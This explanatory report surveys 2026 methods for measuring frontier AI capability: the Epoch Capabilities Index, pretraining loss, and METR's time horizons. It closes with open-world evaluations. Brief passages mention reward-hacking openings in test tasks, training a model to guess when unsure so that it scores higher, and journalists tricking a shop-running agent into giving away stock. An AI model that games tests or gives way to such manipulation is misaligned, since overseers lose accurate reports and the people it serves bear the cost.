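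On the real data, they found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold threshold they had set. The estimated change came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models are still a natural explanation for the faster rate, but either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

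Epoch AI revisited the question in September 2026 with newer data. It fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to those with reasoning, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The line for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rose by 14. Because Epoch AI chose in advance to split the models by reasoning, any change in the rate would appear to come from reasoning, so the two rates are better evidence that progress sped up than of why it did.

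Epoch AI fitted the second line to models released up to June 2026, so a later model's score offers a small test of the index as a forecasting tool. Extended to 3 September, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the line predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166. The prediction was close, but the test was easy to pass, because even a model no better than Claude Fable 5, which had scored 162.5 in June, would have fallen within the interval.

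### Where the index stands in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 put it in first place, Lee reports. Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. By 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had joined GPT-6 Astra in first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November the leaders were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

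Claude Fable 5.1's score thus rose two points after its release, though the model itself may not have improved. Epoch AI fits the index to all the data at once, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. New results for Fable 5.1 itself, or a change in the method, could also explain the rise. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

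The order of the leading models is also uncertain. In the September data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and the intervals for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost the same. Such intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better, because the models share part of the error. For example, if the index places the hard benchmarks too low, it also places all the models that do well on them too low. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that produces a range of plausible scales, so an analyst can compare two models directly by counting how often one beats the other across those scales.

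### One number for uneven abilities

A single score can't show that a model is stronger in some areas than in others. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results matched those expected of a model with an index score of 170, a record at the time, but its software engineering results matched those expected of a model at 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score but reached 167 on software engineering, so a company that used overall scores to choose between them for coding would have picked the weaker one.

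Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They cite an analysis in which two factors explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. The second, which the analyst named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

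They defend the single number on the grounds that it predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It works less well when people are included, because no single ordering of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easily and do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, whereas many models struggle with the puzzles and do well on the science questions.

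Researchers have therefore extended the index to four abilities. In their version, each benchmark has four weights, one for each ability:

expected score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The full version also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering tests. As of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, but human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles.

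The four-ability version predicted unseen scores much better than the single number did. But it had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that a field's experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The result for older question-answering is close to meaningless because nobody had given those tests to the newest models.

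With the data available in 2026, the general index is probably the best choice for tracking progress over several years, while a separate score for each field is more useful for choosing a model or judging a particular risk. Epoch AI publishes such scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Running more models on the same benchmarks would improve a four-ability scale more than better statistics would.

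### The choice of tests

An index reflects only the benchmarks that go into it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Some models would have ranked differently if the set had included more tests of vision or of patience with confused customers.

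The method would also count a 1,000-question benchmark roughly twice if someone split it into two similar ones of 500, although no model had answered any new questions. This happens because the ECI uses only the overall score on each benchmark, which is all that many evaluators publish. Item response theory normally uses the result of each question, so it does not matter how the questions are grouped. Results for individual questions would fix the problem, which is one more reason for evaluators to publish them.

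Ho and colleagues reply that anyone who dislikes their selection can apply the method to a different one, and they have released the code. This is a fair answer for researchers, but most other readers will see only the published number.

### Developers can train for the tests

Developers know which benchmarks count towards the index and can train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI accepts this criticism and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for the benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best closed models.

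Developers also choose which of their own results to publish. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards, which report a model's score whether it is high or low.

An index is harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, because a suspiciously high score on one test has little effect when the other scores are lower. But this protection fails if every developer trains for the same kinds of task. Scores would then rise together on many benchmarks, and the rise would look like a gain in general capability. There are signs that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

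### An index in numbered versions

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, instead combines a selected set of tests into one score and periodically replaces the set. By late October 2026 the score had reached version 5, which Lambert (2026) discusses in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*.

Saturation makes such replacements necessary. Suppose an index is the average of ten tests and the leading models score 95% on five of them. Perfect scores on those five would raise the average by only 2.5 points, so half of the index can barely separate the leading models. The ECI has less need for new versions because a saturated benchmark automatically loses its influence on the scores of strong models, while still helping to place weak ones.

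The drawback of new versions is that their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Evaluators can run some older models on the new version, but they can't convert the other old scores by shifting them all by the same number of points. A weak model might lose 5 points and a strong one 20, depending on which tests they had been passing.

A fixed set of tests also has the advantages that every model takes the same ones and that readers can check an average with a calculator, while few could check the ECI. That simplicity is probably worth more than a long history when choosing between models on sale today, but the ECI is clearly better for measuring progress since 2023.

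Both kinds of index need a supply of good new tests, and a better formula for combining results does not provide them. Lambert argues that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

### Pretraining loss

Another possible measure, the loss, needs no tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln p, and these losses are averaged over the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two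 equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 and proposed that developers use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models got below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the publication as rare transparency from a company that keeps its models closed.

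Loss avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks. It changes smoothly, so a slightly better model gets a slightly better result instead of passing or failing. Nobody has to write questions or grade answers. Loss also has no ceiling like the 100% on a test, although even a perfect model could not bring it down to zero because some text is unpredictable.

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same unseen sample of its own code. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

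A faster fall at one company does not prove that the whole field has sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, research would have progressed at an ordinary rate, but the gains would not have appeared in the record until OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs. The ECI weakly supports this explanation. GPT-6 Astra was close to the existing trend and far from a sevenfold acceleration, but the index reflects later stages of training as well as pretraining.

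### What loss says about usable ability

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Loss does not measure this stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it to set limits.

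Anthropic supported the argument with OpenAI's own models. The first two columns below come from Anthropic's reply, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. The last column shows Epoch AI's public scores from September.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
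| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 14 points higher on the ECI, which is most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about 9 points lower. Anthropic had an interest in the argument, but the public index shows the same pattern.

The difference is even larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. On the ECI they score 126 and 153, so anyone who followed only the loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

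In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress in general is not reflected in loss. He predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss after pretraining and their release dates. Among models with the same loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently between the stages of training.

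Even a reliable link between loss and the ECI would not show what a model can do. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People can match abilities to losses afterwards, but someone deciding whether a new model is dangerous needs to know its abilities beforehand. Loss seems most useful as an early warning of a much stronger model, to be followed by tests of what the finished model can do.

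### Who can check a loss figure

Outsiders can recalculate the loss of open-weight models, as Ivanov did with web pages, code and other text published after the models' training data ended. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-6.2 Astra, because it would require the model from before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to each token, and the test text, which is OpenAI's private code. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI describes the sample as small.

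Figures from different companies are not comparable either. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

Part of the difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, so the second looks worse even though it predicts the passage just as well. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the problem.

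Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on a sample of code without making them better at anything else. Ivanov's result was about the same whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture, which makes this less of a worry, at least for open-weight models.

A developer could easily make its model's loss worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model. Subtler changes could raise the loss slightly without looking absurd. If regulators ever tied rules to a maximum capability, developers would have a reason to make such changes.

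Outside access would not automatically make the evidence public. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Checking a loss figure would reveal much less confidential information. A third-party evaluator could collect recent text, keep it secret and have every developer run its pretrained models on that same text under supervision. The evaluator would then need to publish only each model's loss per character.

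## Measuring ability by human working time

An index score of 150 or a loss of 0.8 means little to someone who wants to know what a model can do at work. METR instead reports ability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. METR can use only tasks that people have completed or whose length experts can estimate, whereas the ECI can use almost any benchmark.

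### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For three attempts of one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. One very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average.

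Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

After the models have attempted the same tasks several times, METR fits a curve for each model. The formula, as METR gives it in a March 2026 note on its statistics, is

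p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's human time, p(t) is the predicted success rate and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. The fit finds two numbers for each model: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 to 20 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 10 to 20 hours.

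Suppose a hypothetical model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the 50% point lies halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. The odds fall sixteenfold as the task length rises sixteenfold, so β is 1.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

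horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is 2 hours × 1/4, or 30 minutes, which matches the data. A second model with the same two-hour horizon at 50% but a β of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours × 1/16, or 7.5 minutes. The two models look identical on a chart of 50% horizons, but the first is much more dependable on short tasks.

METR fits the curve to all the tasks at once. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so it groups the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time.

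The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% horizon. In January 2026 METR warned that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately. A model that improves at very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that estimate would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin it.

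### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The people whose working times are used are also new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

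Evaluators also can't make a task longer by repeating it. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. In its original announcement, METR said that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

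A model's chance of success varies among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's mixed results showed. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt had been an independent draw at the rate METR's curve predicts. Much of a task's difficulty for a particular model is therefore unrelated to the task's length.

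A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the tasks used to measure it. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted AI success at understanding video, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of workplace tasks. If long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones, the curve is flat and the point where it crosses 50% is almost meaningless.

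The tasks are also cleaner than most real work because they are self-contained and software can check whether an agent succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between performance on these tasks and on real work is enormous. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the horizons that METR's method would give recent models, then compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

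Some of that difference comes from the requests themselves, since employees may ask for vague or impossible things. Naam's estimates are also extrapolated from an index rather than measured by METR. Even if they were several times too high, a large gap would remain. METR has never claimed that its hours forecast how much office work a model can take over, and they do so poorly.

### Version 1.1

On METR's first suite of 170 tasks, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By the end of 2025, the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. Most of the updates fixed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. METR also moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect.

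The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14. The times for the rest were estimates.

METR reran 14 of the 33 models it had tested earlier. It left out the others because companies had withdrawn them, they needed a substantially different scaffold, or they were far behind the best models at release. The table shows some of the changes.

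| Model | 50% horizon, first version | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and only slightly to the new software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, so no single change is alarming.

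Together, however, they made the trend steeper, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says that this is a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

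METR accepted this drawback because it considered the new suite better, which seems right. It also published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers can see how much of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. Few benchmark makers do this. The next revision would be easier to interpret if METR wrote down a rule for choosing tasks before anyone saw how the models perform.

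The new suite did not last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it "nearly saturated".

### The 16-hour ceiling

In February, METR published a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The data contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

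A horizon is easiest to measure when many tasks are shorter than it and many are longer. METR's suite has 197 tasks shorter than eight hours but none longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. For two stronger models with the same β and 50% horizons of 20 and 40 hours, the formula predicts success on 53% and 63% of 16-hour tasks. On ten such tasks, the better model would solve about one more on average, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

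The interval is lopsided for the same reason. The tasks Opus 4.6 solved show that its horizon is at least several hours, but an upper limit has to come from tasks it failed, and there were few of those.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Readers could tell that the model was strong, but not whether it was slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

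A month later METR tried to set an upper limit on the ability of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release. It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on earlier trends, mistakes it had seen in the model's work and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

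### Small choices with large effects

The method of analysis also matters more near the ceiling. Until March 2026, METR's fit unintentionally penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% further out, beyond most of the tasks, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

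In its March note, METR also tested several other choices. The table shows how they would change Opus 4.6's horizon. The last two rows apply METR's general estimates for leading models to the model's 12-hour horizon.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
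| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | About 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |

In the second row, the model does better but gets a lower score because of how the logistic curve is fitted. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even occasional failures there flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls to nine hours while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

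The third row might suggest contamination. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. If so, the row shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

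Noise in the human times raises the time horizons of the best models through a selection effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so solving them raises a model's horizon more than it should.

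Nearly all the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, although the new estimates generally stay within the published intervals. So 12 hours is probably towards the high end for Opus 4.6 on these tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical decisions.

### The harder suite of November 2026

In METR's next large update, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at those requiring judgement.

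*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks the best models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

These figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours, compared with about 40 in a working week, in early September, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that almost any result between 20 and 200 hours would also have fit the trend.

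The new result has its own source of error, which running the models more times cannot reduce. If the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, as most were in version 1.1, and are no more accurate than before, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. Averaging over many tasks removes some of this error, but it would not correct a consistent tendency among experts to overestimate or underestimate long projects.

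In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, the best model reached 40 hours in September, about four months before the end of the year. In March, after seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. At the November doubling time, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in September to about 86 by the end of December, so the revised forecast may turn out slightly too high.

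### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend, and required only that it never slope downwards:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. All models share the same f and β.

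The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI, a half-hour task in this suite is not much harder than a two-minute one. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by hiding some task families, fitting on the others and predicting the hidden results. On all 12 measures of accuracy, their estimates beat those from a version of METR's method that METR had found to predict better than its published one. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

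The study mostly revises the chart's earlier points and has little effect on the latest ones. It does not challenge the exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of ability, α, match METR's horizons almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996). METR's chart seems to track ability well, but distances on it do not always match the hours shown on the axis.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the November suite. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If 50-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 20-hour ones, a small improvement in the models would raise the horizon sharply. If they were much harder, the horizon would stall while models kept improving. A standard fit would not reveal either problem, so evaluators should plot each new task's difficulty against its human time before announcing a change in the trend.

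### Why the trend is sturdier than the hours

METR treats each human working time as if it were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) instead carries the uncertainty in these times through to the time horizons, including uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of testers and estimated times.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful people's times suggest. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could really be about 5 or 28 hours.

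If METR's testers are all twice as slow as the average professional, every human time is twice as long as it should be, and so is every horizon. The time it takes for the horizon to double stays the same, because every horizon is off by the same factor.

If METR's times understate how long an average professional would need, and do so by a larger factor on longer tasks, the error does not cancel out when calculating how quickly a model family's horizon doubles. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Its times might be right for one-hour tasks, while an average professional would need 16 hours for a task listed at eight. A model family whose horizon grew from one hour to eight in a year on METR's scale would have doubled it three times, or once every four months. Measured against the average professional, the horizon would have grown from one hour to 16, which is four doublings,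 or one every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data and asked METR to provide it. METR does say that its testers on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

A stable doubling time also provides little information about future progress. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to the version 1.1 data. The models fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

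METR's analysis of noise suggests that the horizons of leading models are too high, while the treatment of failed attempts suggests that they are too low. Nobody has combined these two corrections to the human working times, so a reader can reasonably trust a horizon's order of magnitude but not much more. The doubling time was more stable in these checks, but replacing some of the tasks in version 1.1 had shortened it by a fifth. The choice of tasks therefore probably matters more to the reliability of the trend than the accuracy of the human times.

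### Tasks that take weeks

Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon still works for tasks that take weeks. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to divide between people, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is slightly easier to divide, but the parts still affect each other. A month-long project often benefits from being divided, and a team may finish it much sooner than one person could. Projects that take years are almost always collections of smaller ones.

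In an extreme version of this view, the horizon would eventually stop mattering. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some dividing up the work as managers and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that a list of tasks doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people would, so this approach may work for a surprising number of software projects.

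On tasks that would take a person weeks or months, an agent's chances may depend more on how precisely the task is specified than on how long it would take a person. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser and a compiler, tasks of this length that had unusually precise specifications. On tasks like these, Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours in March, when METR's estimate for its usual tasks was 12 hours.

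One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. A hundred-question arithmetic test would count as very short, because a hundred people could finish it in under a minute. A proof that depends on one long chain of thought would still take a team most of the time it takes one person. This measure is closer to what METR wants to capture, but it would be even harder to observe. METR would have to hire whole teams or ask experts to guess how a team would divide the work, and those guesses would probably be less accurate than their guesses about one person.

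Human time also becomes impractical to measure as tasks get longer. People can attempt different tasks in parallel, but timing a three-month task still takes at least three months. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 600 hours around November 2027. At about 40 hours a week, 600 hours is roughly 3.6 months of work, so from then on the best horizon would double before one person could finish a task of that length.

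METR could rely entirely on estimated times, as it largely did for the long tasks in version 1.1, but the unit would lose much of its appeal, which is that somebody actually did the work. It might be better to keep the measured scale for tasks of up to a week or two and describe each longer project individually, with its specification, cost and what the agents got wrong.

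## Testing on real work that cannot be graded automatically

When a project takes weeks, software can seldom tell whether an agent did it well. Somebody has to look at what the agent did and judge the result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should work this way more often, because tasks that suit automatic grading can make models look either better or worse than they are. (Kapoor also led the work on the HAL leaderboard.)

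### How automatic grading misleads

If evaluators can describe a task precisely enough for software to grade it, developers can train models on thousands of similar tasks. Evaluation and training have become hard to tell apart, and Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. A model trained this way can do well on the test without becoming as useful as its score suggests. For example, a model scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions if it guesses when unsure, but a doctor needs to know that it is unsure.

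Scores can also be too low. An agent that could otherwise do the job may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, exceeds a website's request limit or gets stuck on a badly designed button. Someone watching a single run can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue, but nobody can do this for hundreds of runs.

Small budgets have the same effect. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million per model, so benchmark makers choose cheaper tasks. They need many tasks to measure average performance, though a single success is enough to show that an agent can do a task at all.

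### What counts as an open-world evaluation

In an open-world evaluation, an AI agent attempts a long, messy, real-world task, and people study one or a few attempts closely. Kapoor and colleagues consider five features when deciding whether an evaluation qualifies: whether the agent deals with live users and services, whether the task would take a person days or weeks, how few tasks there are, whether people may help with incidental obstacles, and whether the verdict comes mainly from reading the logs. No single feature is decisive, so they include the compiler project even though it took place in an isolated environment. They exclude Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser because it mainly aimed to fix the browser, not to find out what the agent could do.

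They describe ten examples from February 2025 to March 2026, including these seven:

| Project | Duration | Cost | What the agents achieved | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Pokémon Red | Weeks | Not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Stuck in one place for about 80 hours |
| Running an office shop | Weeks | Not disclosed | Made a weekly profit in the second phase | Journalists tricked the agent into giving away stock |
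| Web browser | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 | Displayed simple websites | Far from production quality |
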